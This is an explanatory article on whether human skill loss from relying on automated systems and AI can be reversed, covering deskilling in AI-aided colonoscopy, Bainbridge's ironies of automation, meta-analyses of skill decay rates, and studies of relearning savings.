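# How reversible is human skill loss from reliance on automated systems

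## What counts as losing a skill and getting it back

People who hand a task to a machine can get worse at doing it themselves. Engineers and psychologists were already writing about this in the early 1980s, mostly about pilots and industrial plant operators. The concern now extends to doctors, programmers and students who work with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the debate is about whether the loss happens at all. How much of it people can reverse is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as losing a skill and what counts as getting it back.

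### A doctor with the software off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland installed software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. The centres were part of a trial that used the date to decide which patients had software-aided examinations, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether the doctors found adenomas as often on the off days as they had before the software was installed.

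Suppose one of these doctors does worse on a day without the software than she used to. Her skill may have declined because the software did part of the searching for weeks and she practised less. She may instead have a reliance habit, meaning reduced effort or attention in someone used to help. Because she expects a marker to appear, she looks less hard. This lowers her unaided performance (how well she does the task with the automated system off), though her skill may be intact. A younger colleague who trained with the software from his first week might do just as badly because he never learned to find a flat, pale polyp without a marker. Some declines have nothing to do with the doctor, because patients and workload change from month to month.

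The remedy depends on which of these is true. A faded skill needs practice, while a habit of relying on the software might need only a reminder or a few days without it. The colleague who never learned the skill needs all the training he missed.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that a habit of reliance explains the fall in performance. They assume that people naturally over-rely on such systems and become less motivated and less focused without them. The design of the trial lends this some support, since the doctors never went long without an unassisted examination, and a skill in regular use should not fade much. But *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* treats it as uncertain whether changes in focus or gaze are involved. Studies also disagree about whether performance falls at all, since *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence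 in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, found no obvious deskilling.

In principle, timing could distinguish a habit from a faded skill. If the doctor is told to search as though the software did not exist, a habit should disappear within a session or two, while a faded skill should return gradually as she practises. Another approach is to measure effort directly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) took AI help away from people partway through a set of problems, then counted how many they solved and how many they skipped, using skips as a measure of persistence. Skips don't cleanly separate lack of effort from lost skill, though, because people who have lost the skill will probably skip more too.

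A habit can also be a way of working. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) gives the example of a clinician used to step-by-step prompts from an AI system, who may keep reasoning one step at a time after the prompts are gone instead of planning ahead. Such a person does worse alone without having become lazy, and may not have forgotten anything.

### The terms

Skill decay is the drop in performance after a period in which a person does not use a learned skill. The retention interval is the time between the last practice of the skill and the next test of it. Both ideas come from research on people who stop using a skill entirely, such as someone who learns to juggle and does not try again for a year. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) reviewed research of this kind, on trained skills and knowledge after long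 periods of nonuse.

Automation makes the retention interval harder to determine. The juggler stops on a particular day, but the doctor with polyp-marking software still does colonoscopies and has handed over one part of the job, and only on some days. She may not notice that she has lost her skill at that part, because the examinations as a whole keep going well.

Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task during the learning years. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, apply both terms to medical training and add "mis-skilling" for wrong behaviour that the AI system's errors reinforce. Writers do not distinguish the terms very carefully. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*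 includes under deskilling trainees whose visual recognition stays underdeveloped because they rely on software to spot things for them. That is mostly never-skilling, and the distinction matters here because a person can only regain a skill they once had.

Relearning is practice that brings a faded skill back towards its former level. Psychologists measure how much easier it is than the first learning with a quantity called savings, which goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of the 1880s:

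savings = (original time − relearning time) / original time

If a nurse needed 40 hours to master a procedure and 10 hours to relearn it after a long gap, the savings are (40 − 10) / 40, or 75%. If she needed 40 hours again, the savings are zero, and by this measure she retained nothing from the first training. The formula doesn't apply to someone who never learned the procedure, because there is no original learning time.

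The amount a skill decays can differ from its savings, meaning how much less practice it takes to relearn the skill than to learn it the first time. Two people may drop equally far on the first test after a gap, yet one may be back to normal by the afternoon while the other needs weeks. A poor first test shows that performance has fallen, but not that the skill is gone. Testing how easily a skill comes back requires letting people practise.

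Skill loss is hard to measure because a test also gives some practice. If researchers ask a returning pilot to fly ten approaches and average the scores, the later approaches include some relearning, so the average understates the decay seen on the first attempt. Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, warn that studies need to separate decay from relearning. They also warn about the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Someone who returns after a year may work more slowly but make no more errors than before, and a researcher who counts only errors would report no change.

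Psychologists distinguish between declarative knowledge, which is knowing facts, and procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do something. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the contrast famous in 1949 as "knowing that" and "knowing how". An endoscopist can describe a flat adenoma perfectly and still miss one during a colonoscopy, and a retired pilot may land a plane smoothly but be unable to recite the checklist. Facts and know-how may fade at different speeds, so a written exam is a poor check on a practical skill. Most professional work requires both. Diagnosis, for example, takes knowledge of diseases and the ability to notice which facts matter for a particular patient.

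### The SD unit

Studies of skill loss measure different things, such as words typed, seconds taken or polyps found. To compare their results, researchers express each change in standard deviation (SD) units, which give its size relative to the usual spread between people's scores on the test.

Dividing a loss in skill by the standard deviation (SD) of the original scores makes it possible to compare losses measured in different units, such as polyps and metres. Suppose a group of trainees finds an average of 70 of the 100 polyps in a set of recorded examinations at the end of their course. The SD is 10, so roughly two thirds of them score between 60 and 80. After six months without practice, their average falls to 65, a loss of 5 / 10 = 0.5 SD. Suppose also that a group of pilots has an average error of 20 metres on a manual approach, with an SD of 6 metres, and that the average error rises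 to 23 metres after a gap. That is also a loss of 0.5 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.5 SD takes the average trainee down to a level that about 31% of the original group were below.

The size of a loss in standard deviations (SD) depends on how alike the people were to begin with. If the trainees had all scored within a few points of each other, with an SD of 2, the same loss of 5 polyps would be 2.5 SD and would look alarming. The unit also doesn't reflect how much people had learned. If the trainees found 30 polyps before the course and 70 after it, a loss of 5 is an eighth of what they gained. If they had started at 60, it would be half. It helps to look at both the loss in SD and the share of the gain that was lost, where a study gives both.

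### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of how automation wears away skills is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial control rooms. It begins with the jobs that designers leave for people. Engineers automate a process because the machine runs it better than a person would, and they keep a person for whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, that person watches the system and takes over when it fails.

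Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the ability to judge how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent years watching gauges may therefore perform like a novice when he takes over. He will also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary shift.

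Mental skills have the same problem. People recall what they use often, and operators learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this experience. She also saw that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators to monitor them, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills, a problem that decades later became known as never-skilling. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice on the job.

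Some of the problems people have when they take over from an automated system come from not knowing what the process is doing, rather than from lost skill. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Even a skilled person who takes over suddenly lacks that knowledge, and needs only some time to build it. Researchers who test people in the first minute after an automated system fails will count this as lost skill unless the test allows for it.

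The argument is strongest where a person must step in and the system can't be stopped, as in an aircraft. Where a plant can be shut down simply and cheaply, Bainbridge advised letting it shut down automatically, and then the operator's loss of skill matters little. The argument also fits full automation better than it fits an aid. A doctor whose software marks polyps still steers the camera and looks at the screen, so she keeps some of the practice that a control-room operator who only monitors loses. How much she keeps probably varies from aid to aid, since an AI system that drafts a whole diagnosis leaves less for her to do than one that draws a box around a polyp.

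To prevent the loss, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea was "laughable", giving them time on a simulator. Either would be refresher practice, which is occasional practice meant to keep a little-used skill or bring it back. Whether such practice restores a skill after years of neglect is a separate question.

### What "reversible" means

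Calling a loss reversible runs together three things that one can measure separately.

One aspect of recovery is how completely the skill returns, and the answer depends on the baseline. A surgeon who comes back after five years may match her own old scores and still lag behind colleagues who kept operating and improved. She has recovered relative to her past performance, but not relative to the level she would have reached without the break.

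Another is how long relearning takes, both in hours of practice and in calendar time. Savings measure only the hours. Thirty hours of relearning could fit into a week on a simulator, but they would take two and a half years for someone who gets one unaided hour a month, and much of what she relearns may fade between sessions.

Whether people regain a skill also depends on whether anyone will pay for retraining. Retraining requires instructors and simulators, and people work more slowly and perhaps less well while they practise without help. In medicine, this affects patients too. Whoever pays may not benefit. A hospital that retrains its doctors, for example, loses some of them to other hospitals, and the benefit may only appear when the software fails. So a skill that people regain easily in an experiment may never come back in ordinary life, because nobody schedules the practice.

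The answers also depend on whether an individual or an organisation has lost the skill. For an individual, loss and recovery depend on memory, practice and perhaps age. An organisation can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, if the only people who had it retire. It can also regain the skill in a day by hiring someone who has it, provided such a person exists. A seventy-year-old surgeon may never recover her old dexterity, but her hospital can easily hire another surgeon who has it.

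A society has difficulty recovering a skill when nobody who has it is left to hire. Retraining then has to start from documents and trial and error, and documents are incomplete because much expertise is tacit knowledge. People cannot fully write this knowledge down, and they pass it on by working together. A society is also slow to notice the loss, because the skill seems safe while the last people who trained without the machine are still working, and it disappears as they retire. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, expects something like this in software. In an interview for *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), he predicted that the next generations of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well if they lack hands-on experience. The profession may then lose skills that these programmers never learned.

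Lock-in is a state that people could leave in principle but don't, because leaving is too difficult or expensive, or because nobody is able or motivated to leave. The lock-in claim about AI is that dependence on it could become permanent in this way even if each person's skill loss, taken alone, were reversible.

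## How fast unused skills fade

The best estimates of how fast people lose an unused skill come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In most of these studies, researchers train a group of people, test them when the training ends, and test them again after days or months without practice. They express the change between the two tests in standard deviations and call it an effect size.

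In *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman pooled 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, covering only skills that involve movement, from following a moving target with a control stick to putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube. For each month without regular use, people lost on average 0.08 SD on measures of accuracy, and 0.06 SD on both measures of speed and measures that mix speed with accuracy. People had lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

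### What the average loss amounts to

At 0.08 SD a month, accuracy falls by 0.96 SD over a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, a trainee who scored at the average on the last day of her course would then perform at about the 17th percentile of the freshly trained. A classmate who started at the 90th percentile would drop to about the 63rd if he lost the same amount.

The average trainee's real loss is probably larger. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the doctoral dissertation behind the article, fits a straight line to the losses. For accuracy, the line starts 0.25 SD below the end-of-training score, even for a gap close to zero. With that drop included, the loss after twelve months is 1.18 SD, which puts the average trainee at about the 12th percentile of end-of-training scores. The initial drop may occur because people are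 rusty on their first attempt after any gap, or because skill falls steeply in the first days and more slowly later, a pattern a straight line cannot fit.

Tatel also measured how much people gained in training and used this to estimate how long the whole gain lasts. The table gives these estimates alongside the half-loss times from the article.

| Measure | Gain from training | Loss after 12 months | Share of gain left after 12 months | Half the gain gone | Whole gain gone |
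|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 SD | 1.18 SD | 20% | 6.5 months | about 15 months |
| Speed | 1.89 SD | 0.90 SD | 52% | 13 months | about 27 months |
| Mixed | 2.47 SD | 1.33 SD | 46% | 11 months | about 30 months |

Mixed measures show the largest loss after a year, but people keep a larger share of their gain on these measures than on accuracy because they gained much more initially. Most of the mixed measures came from medical and dental tasks, at which beginners probably start from a very low level, so the rows are not directly comparable.

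How much such a loss matters depends on the standard the job demands. Suppose the pass mark on a resuscitation test is 1 SD below the average score at the end of the course, so that 84% of trainees pass. If scores fall by 1.18 SD after twelve months without using the skill, about 43% would pass. Actual pass rates can be much lower. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a first-aid and life-support test two years after certification.

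Losses also varied widely around the average. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy losses between studies, and about 5% for speed. Even among studies with equally long gaps, accuracy losses typically differed from the average by 0.65 SD. After a year, a difference of that size would mean a loss of about 0.5 SD for a skill that lasts better than average and about 1.8 SD for one that lasts worse. The figure of 0.08 therefore can't be used to predict how quickly a particular surgeon will lose a particular skill.

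### Mental skills and physical skills

Two earlier meta-analyses covered mental as well as physical tasks, though with much less evidence about long gaps. Arthur and colleagues started with 189 data points and dropped 11 outliers. They found almost no loss within a day of training. For gaps of more than a year, they reported a loss of 1.4 SD in the abstract and 1.27 SD in the results table, based on only three data points. They mistakenly described the larger loss as performance at "less than 92%" of the earlier level. A loss of 1.4 SD means that the average person did worse after the gap than about 92% of the group had done before it.

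Between those two ends, the loss that Arthur and colleagues report does not grow steadily with time. It was 1.01 SD after gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 SD after one to three months, and 1.39 SD after three to six months. People do not regain skill without practice, so the smaller loss at one to three months must come from differences between the tasks in each group of studies. When Tatel applied the same method to movement skills alone, using studies published by 1998, the loss of accuracy within the first week was only 0.13 SD. Arthur and colleagues had included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which Tatel suspects people forget much faster.

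Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010; published as a book chapter by Wang and colleagues in 2013) pooled 111 effects from 35 manuscripts, all on training relevant to workplaces. The average loss was 0.38 SD. After more than a day without use, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 SD, with no clear straight-line relation to the length of the gap. No gap was longer than 180 days, which makes such a relation hard to detect.

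Both analyses found that mental skills fade faster than physical ones, and most of the work people now hand to AI is mental. Arthur and colleagues estimated a loss of 1.15 SD for tasks that require perception, problem-solving or decisions, and 0.75 SD for tasks that require strength or coordination. In Wang's data, losses were largest on tasks with moderate mental demands and hardly any physical ones, and smallest on tasks with strong physical demands and few mental ones.

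Some of this gap between mental and physical tasks comes from how researchers scored them. Arthur and colleagues found losses about three times as large on accuracy as on speed, and researchers scored 87% of the mental tasks for accuracy, compared with 72% of the physical ones. By a rough calculation, this difference alone would produce a gap of about 0.1 SD, a quarter of the 0.4 SD they found.

Mental skills may last better in ordinary life than in these studies. Earlier researchers had argued that mental skills should fade more slowly because people can practise them in their heads. Arthur and colleagues wanted to measure disuse alone, so they left out every study in which people rehearsed during the gap. A doctor who lets software suggest diagnoses, but still reads about cases and argues over them with colleagues, is rehearsing those skills.

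### What speeds or slows the loss

Time may not itself be the cause of skill decay. Psychologists have offered two main explanations, that the memory of a movement weakens when a person does not use it and that skills learned later interfere with retrieving the old one. If interference is the main cause, what people do during the gap matters as much as how long it lasts, and someone who spends it learning a new way to do the same job may lose more than someone on holiday. The pooled studies mostly compare gaps of different lengths, so they cannot show which explanation is right. They do show that skills last longer under several conditions.

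Tatel found that people lost accuracy on real-world tasks 0.11 SD a month more slowly than on artificial laboratory tasks. The pooled average loss was only 0.08 SD a month, which suggests that the laboratory tasks raised the average and that practical skills fade more slowly than 0.08 SD a month. Possible reasons are that people care more about skills they expect to use and that real-world tasks are more complex. Medical, military and sporting skills did not clearly differ from one another.

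Complexity itself seems to help people retain skills, though its effect is hard to separate from that of realism. Tatel and Ackerman rated each task on how many steps it has, how closely people must time and coordinate the steps, and how much conditions change along the way. People generally kept complex skills better, most clearly on mixed measures. Wang and colleagues found a loss of 0.50 SD for tasks with few steps and 0.26 SD for tasks with many. The loss was 0.61 SD for tasks in stable conditions and 0.20 SD for tasks in changing conditions. Tasks that need close coordination were the exception, with larger losses than tasks that need little. The usual explanation for the general pattern is that people must pay more attention to learn a complex task, so they learn it more thoroughly.

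Researchers also used to be confident that skill at continuous tasks, such as steering, lasts much better than skill at fixed sequences, such as a preflight check. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, probably because most of the continuous tasks in their data were mental. Tatel found a clear advantage for continuous tasks only on mixed measures. The distinction may not help much outside the laboratory, because many jobs contain both kinds of task. A surgeon, for example, adjusts continuously through some steps of an operation and performs others by rote.

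Occasional use matters more for people who work with automated systems, because they seldom stop doing a task entirely. Tatel compared studies in which people had some chance to perform the skill during the gap, such as an earlier test, a hospital rotation or access to a simulator, with studies in which they had none. People who had a chance lost accuracy 0.06 SD a month more slowly, a difference equal to most of the average rate of loss. Speed showed no such benefit, though few studies of speed included these chances. The comparison is crude, because researchers rarely recorded how often people used the skill, and a single test counted the same as months of access to a simulator. It therefore can't show how much practice a working pilot needs. But it suggests that a doctor who works without software on some days loses accuracy much more slowly than the average rate implies.

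Arthur and colleagues found their largest difference between people who returned to the same place and procedure for the second test and people who did not. Those who returned to the same conditions lost 0.94 SD, while the others lost 2.07 SD. Only four data points came from changed conditions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If it is real, a skill that someone learned on one machine and suddenly needs on another will appear to have faded more than the time since its last use would suggest.

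### How well people learned the skill at first

The evidence is mixed on whether people who learn a skill more thoroughly keep it longer. Overlearning is practice that continues after a person can already do the task correctly. An earlier meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that overlearning gave a moderate benefit of 0.63 SD on later tests. Arthur and colleagues found very little benefit, but 83% of their data points had no information on overlearning. Tatel found that the number of practice trials was not informative about retention.

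The advantage from extra practice can disappear within two years. In an experiment described in a review of skill retention by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, 465 male undergraduates had either one hour or eight hours of practice at keeping a moving indicator on target. Researchers tested them after gaps ranging from a day to two years. More practice led to better performance, but after two years the eight-hour group was no better than the one-hour group. Eight hours is very little compared with professional training, so the result may only show that a modest advantage wears off.

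Prior knowledge also matters. In work from 1979 that Arthur and colleagues discuss, the psychologist Harry Bahrick found that people with earlier training in a subject kept more of it, even though they were no better than the others at the end of the new training. Ability may matter too. In one study, Navy sailors worked at their own pace through courses in electricity and electronics until they had mastered the material, and 18 to 34 days later the more able ones remembered significantly more.

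### Whether the loss levels off

Skill loss cannot stay linear for long. By Tatel's linear estimate, the average trainee loses the whole gain in accuracy after about 15 months and is 0.6 SD below a complete beginner at two years, which makes little sense. The loss must slow down at some point, and it matters for recovery whether that happens only when nothing is left or well before then.

Bahrick's studies of school subjects suggest that forgetting slows long before everything is lost. For *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), he tested the reading, vocabulary and grammar of 733 people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. He also asked which courses they had taken, what grades they got and how much Spanish they had used since, which for most was hardly any. Their knowledge declined for three to six years, quickly at first and then more slowly. It then stayed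 the same for up to 30 years before a final decline. Large parts of what people had learned were still there after 50 years without use. Bahrick called this lasting store of knowledge "permastore".

He also estimated how long individual pieces of knowledge survive. Some lasted up to six years and others more than 25, but none disappeared between six and 25 years. Knowledge that survived the first six years was therefore very likely to last for decades. How much lasted depended on how far people had gone in Spanish and on their grades.

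The late decline may have little to do with disuse. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope point out that an earlier study found a marked fall after 47 years, when the participants were in their late sixties, so ageing could explain it.

Bahrick later found much the same for mathematics. He tested people with multiple-choice questions on school algebra and plane geometry, and argued that students would keep far more over a lifetime if they learned the material over a longer period, according to Education Week's *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge* (1991). *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, an AFT column for teachers by the psychologist Daniel Willingham, reports that the study covered more than 1,000 people, some tested up to 74 years after the course, and that those who had studied mathematics over several years were protected against forgetting.

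These studies have a weakness that the training experiments avoid. Bahrick compared people who had left school recently with others who had left long ago, rather than following the same people for 50 years, and used their grades and courses to estimate what they had once known. Schools change over half a century, and people who take more mathematics probably like it more and are better at it. Still, the long flat stretch in the Spanish results is hard to explain by differences between generations, which would have to cancel out continued forgetting almost exactly for decades.

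A curve that flattens can fit the early figures about as well as a straight line does. Let G be the gain from training, P the part of it that never fades, t the number of months without practice, and k a number that sets how fast the rest disappears. Then

skill left = P + (G − P) × e^(−kt)

If a fifth of the average gain in accuracy (G = 1.49 SD) is permanent, then P = 0.3. With k = 0.15, half the gain is gone after 6.5 months, as in Tatel and Ackerman's estimate. After twelve months the curve leaves 0.5 SD and the straight line leaves 0.3 SD. That difference is small compared with the 0.65 SD by which studies typically vary, so a year of data is hardly enough to distinguish the two. After two years the curve leaves 0.33 SD and has almost stopped falling, while the line has gone below zero.

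Tatel tested curved lines, but for speed and mixed measures they fitted no better than a straight line. One curve fitted accuracy better, but Tatel rejected it because it had people regaining skill without practice at some point. This is weak evidence against levelling off, because Tatel's estimates use gaps of up to two years, and in Bahrick's data the steep part of the fall lasted three to six years. Both sets of results can be right. But Bahrick studied knowledge of Spanish and algebra, and it is less certain that people also keep part of a movement skill permanently. The figure of 15 months for the loss of the whole gain is probably too pessimistic for most skills.

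### Weak points in the estimates

Long gaps are rare in this research. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main data, 44% were shorter than a week, 29 were longer than six months and 14 were longer than a year. Tatel left out two gaps, of five and ten years, because they would have distorted the fitted line. The estimates for the first few months are therefore much more reliable than any for a second year.

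Relearning during the second test also hides some of the loss. In 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes in the dissertation, people did better after the gap than at the end of training. Most of these came from gaps of a week or less, when the second test may have served as extra training. Another 122 came from longer gaps, over which people do not usually improve without practice. Tatel used the score from the first attempt where researchers had reported it, but many had reported only an average over several attempts. In a continuous task, people can also relearn within a single attempt. The first score is the one that matters for someone taking over from a failed machine, because they may get only one attempt.

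In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), Ackerman and Tatel trained 150 people on two air traffic control simulations and two versions of a search task, then tested them again a month later. Different ways of measuring and analysing the results gave biased estimates of how much skill people had lost, especially where people were relearning during the test.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy also hides some losses. Of the 122 unexpected improvements, 16 came with a loss on the other measure. In studies that reported both, losses in speed and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.16).

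The pooled rate may instead be too high, because people lost accuracy 0.09 SD a month more slowly in unpublished dissertations and technical reports than in published studies. Tatel did not think the bias was large, partly because the average loss over all gaps in practice was, if anything, bigger in the unpublished work.

For questions about AI, the most serious limit of this evidence is probably the kinds of skill it covers. Tatel and Ackerman's analysis excludes purely mental tasks and tests that only require people to recognise something. A doctor who relies on polyp-marking software may lose skill at spotting faint shapes on a screen, and none of the three meta-analyses looked closely at perceptual skills of that kind. Arthur and colleagues left them for future research. For diagnosis, programming and writing, the best available figures come from the two older analyses, which include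 very few long gaps without practice.

### People with thousands of hours of practice

Almost everyone in these studies had learned the skill recently, and only to the level reached by the end of a short course. Tatel notes that most trainees never reach the stage at which a skill takes little effort or attention. The average rates may not apply to a surgeon with twenty years of practice, who reached that stage long ago.

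Half-loss times for ordinary trainees might mislead when applied to experts, and how badly depends on whether people lose a fixed amount of skill or a fixed share of it. Suppose an expert performs 3 SD above the newly trained and about 4.5 SD above a beginner. If she loses 0.08 SD a month, after 13 months she has lost about 1 SD and is still about 2 SD above the newly trained. If she instead loses half her skill every 6.5 months, after 13 months she has only a quarter left, which puts her 1.1 SD above a beginner and below the newly trained. Both versions fit the half-loss time for ordinary trainees, and the studies followed too few experts to show which is more accurate.

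Bahrick's results favour the milder version. People who had learned more Spanish kept more of it for decades, and people who had studied mathematics over several years retained their algebra. Experts have usually practised for years, under varied conditions, on complex tasks they care about, and each of these seems to slow the loss. Continuing to do even a little unaided work should also help.

But experts also have to meet a higher standard. Their scores tend to lie close together, so a modest loss can move an expert well down the ranking of her colleagues. If the standard deviation (SD) among experienced surgeons is a third of that among trainees, a surgeon who loses 1 trainee SD falls by 3 SD on the experienced surgeons' scale. She would still operate better than a new graduate, but worse than almost every colleague who had kept practising.

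## Why relearning is faster than first learning

People usually regain a faded skill faster than they first learned it. The losses in the previous section were mostly measured on a first test after a gap, which shows little about how quickly someone recovers once practice starts again. Research on recovery began in the 1880s, but it covers far fewer people than research on loss. Several of its best-known results come from researchers who tested only themselves.

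### How Ebbinghaus measured savings

In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus tried to measure what remains of something a person can no longer recite, using himself as the only subject. In most tests, he timed how long he took to learn eight rows of 13 meaningless syllables, going over each row until he could recite it twice without a mistake. After a break of between 20 minutes and 31 days, he timed how long he took to relearn them to the same standard.

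Ebbinghaus's times for learning and relearning both included the final recitations, which took about 85 seconds for all eight rows of syllables however well he knew them. He therefore subtracted 85 seconds from the original time before calculating the savings as a percentage of it. If the first learning took 1,085 seconds and relearning took 785, he saved 300 of the 1,000 seconds he had originally spent learning, or 30%.

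Over 163 such tests, Ebbinghaus saved 58% of the work after 19 minutes, 34% after a day, about a quarter after six days and a fifth after 31 days. The decline was so slow by then that he expected some benefit to last indefinitely. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* and got similar results. Dros was the only subject and spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

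Psychologists later largely dropped the savings method. Murre and Chessa (2022) give the reasons in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*. People get better at the procedure itself, which can be mistaken for savings. Scores are erratic when the standard is perfect recitation. Percentages from different tests are comparable only if memory grows evenly with practice time.

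Murre and Chessa nevertheless defend the method, with a short proof that relies on even growth. Let L be the original learning time, R the relearning time and v the strength that memory gains per second of practice. At the end of training the strength is vL. If a share f of it survives the gap, relearning has to supply the rest:

vR = vL − f × vL

Dividing by vL and rearranging gives

(L − R) / L = f

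Savings therefore equal the share of the memory that survived, whatever standard the learner had to reach. Ebbinghaus's data fit the assumption well. In another experiment, he repeated lists a set number of times on one day and finished learning them the next. Based on his other results, the equation predicts that after 32 repetitions he would need about 837 seconds on the second day, and he needed 863.

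People learning a practical skill usually improve a lot in the first hours of training and very little in the last, so savings (the share of the original training time not needed for relearning) can differ greatly from the share of the skill that survived.

### Typing, juggling and a turntable

Typing is closer to a working skill than nonsense syllables are. The psychologist Edgar Swift, whose early experiments Tatel describes, practised on a typewriter for 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days. Tatel doesn't give his speeds, but if Swift was back at his old speed by the eleventh day, and his daily sessions were equally long, the savings in practice time were 78%. If he regained only the speed he had first reached on day 40, the savings were 72.5% (11 days compared with 40). If he had already caught up by day 8, they were 84%.

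All these figures are far higher than Ebbinghaus's. He fitted a formula to his savings, and extending it to a gap as long as Swift's gives about 16%, though that is well beyond the 31 days he tested. Swift had practised for 50 days, while Ebbinghaus gave each set of rows well under an hour, and typing has much more structure than random syllables.

The typing study with the longest gap is by a researcher named Hill, who learned with colleagues over five months of daily practice. He tested how fast he could regain the skill after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. The first test had involved practice, and Hill published the two 23 years apart, so by the second he had probably been away from the typewriter for only about half of the 50 years. Swift also taught two people to juggle two balls over 42 days. He tested them monthly for five months, which kept the skill in occasional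 use, and again after 18 months, and he tested one of them after six years.

According to Tatel's summary of these early studies, people usually could not match their old level on the first attempts, but they regained it in less time than they had first needed to reach it. However, the studies had very few participants, and these were often the investigators themselves, who knew what they hoped to find.

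*Long-term retention of a simple motor skill* (Ammons, 1988) had a larger group and proper comparisons. As students, thirteen men had practised holding a stylus on a small brass target that circled on a turntable once a second. They practised for three eight-minute periods with five-minute rests, and repeated the whole session an average of 15.5 years later. Ammons compared them with two groups of newcomers, one about 20 years old and one about 35, who did the same practice and came back after a week.

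For the first eight minutes, the returning men performed much like beginners and improved slowly. After a five-minute rest, their scores jumped to the level of the men who had been away for a week, although their scores then fell faster towards the end of a period. If that jump counts as full recovery, eight minutes of practice restored what had originally taken 24, a saving of about 67%. Ammons calculated savings in several ways, because the result depends on which parts of the curves one compares.

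If he had sent the men home after eight minutes, he would have concluded that 15 years had erased the skill. He argues that people always do better on this task after a rest than unbroken practice would suggest. In his view, the men had kept what they learned but lost this boost, which returns only after some fresh practice and a pause. This may be peculiar to tiring, repetitive tasks, but it is a good reason to distrust any study that measures a long-unused skill in one short sitting.

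### Words after 67 years and shapes after 22

In 1954 the psychologist Richard Atkinson memorised fixed sequences of adjectives so that he could score volunteers' answers as they spoke. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether he still had any memory of them. Atkinson, who co-wrote the paper, learned two new lists. Half of each list kept the 1954 word order and the other half was scrambled. Over 15 rounds he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the old order and 1.6 in the scrambled order. He did not notice that the words came from his old experiment.

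Savings in relearning a list may reflect general improvement at learning lists rather than memory of that list. Comparing old and scrambled sequences helps separate the two, and here the same man learned both kinds on the same days. But the evidence comes from one man and two short lists, and Maxcey and colleagues call the result suggestive and report no statistics for it.

Their other case has more to do with skill. Denis Cousineau, another co-author, trained in 1998 and 1999 to search displays for unfamiliar shapes, in a study with 74 one-hour sessions. After 22 years without practice, he trained again for 15 sessions. His reaction times started at about the level of his twelfth original session and quickly approached his old best. The extra time he needed for each additional shape on the screen, a cleaner measure of searching skill, was close to its old best from the start. When he switched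 to new shapes of the same type, he had to learn the search again, though he began with some advantage over his first training.

Earlier meta-analyses of skill decay included some perceptual tasks, such as visual search and letter detection, but hardly any gaps longer than a year, so this is useful evidence even though it comes from one person. It suggests that a trained perceptual skill can last for decades and is largely specific to the shapes used in training. Cousineau had not searched for the old shapes in the meantime, but he had occasionally seen them while preparing publications, which may have helped.

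### A naval battle after eight weeks

The best evidence for a complex task and a large group comes from a study with a much shorter gap. In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) trained 192 people to command a fleet in a naval warfare simulation that the US Naval Academy also uses. Trainees managed ships, aircraft and submarines at once. Their scores were points earned minus points lost, as a percentage of the points available, and untrained players averaged about −90.

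Eight weeks after a course of about ten hours, the trainees replayed the last mission they had practised and scored 1 to 5 points lower than before, depending on how the researchers had scheduled their training. After four more practice sessions on this and earlier missions, they scored 3 to 4 points above their old level.

The same people did badly on a harder mission they had never seen, which had new equipment and two attacks at once. They averaged about −14 on it, and still about −10 after the retraining. Nobody played this mission before the gap, so it is impossible to know how much of the poor result came from forgetting. Scores at the end of training correlated only weakly with performance on the familiar mission (0.27), and even more weakly with performance on the new one (0.14). Quickly regaining a practised routine may help little in a new situation.

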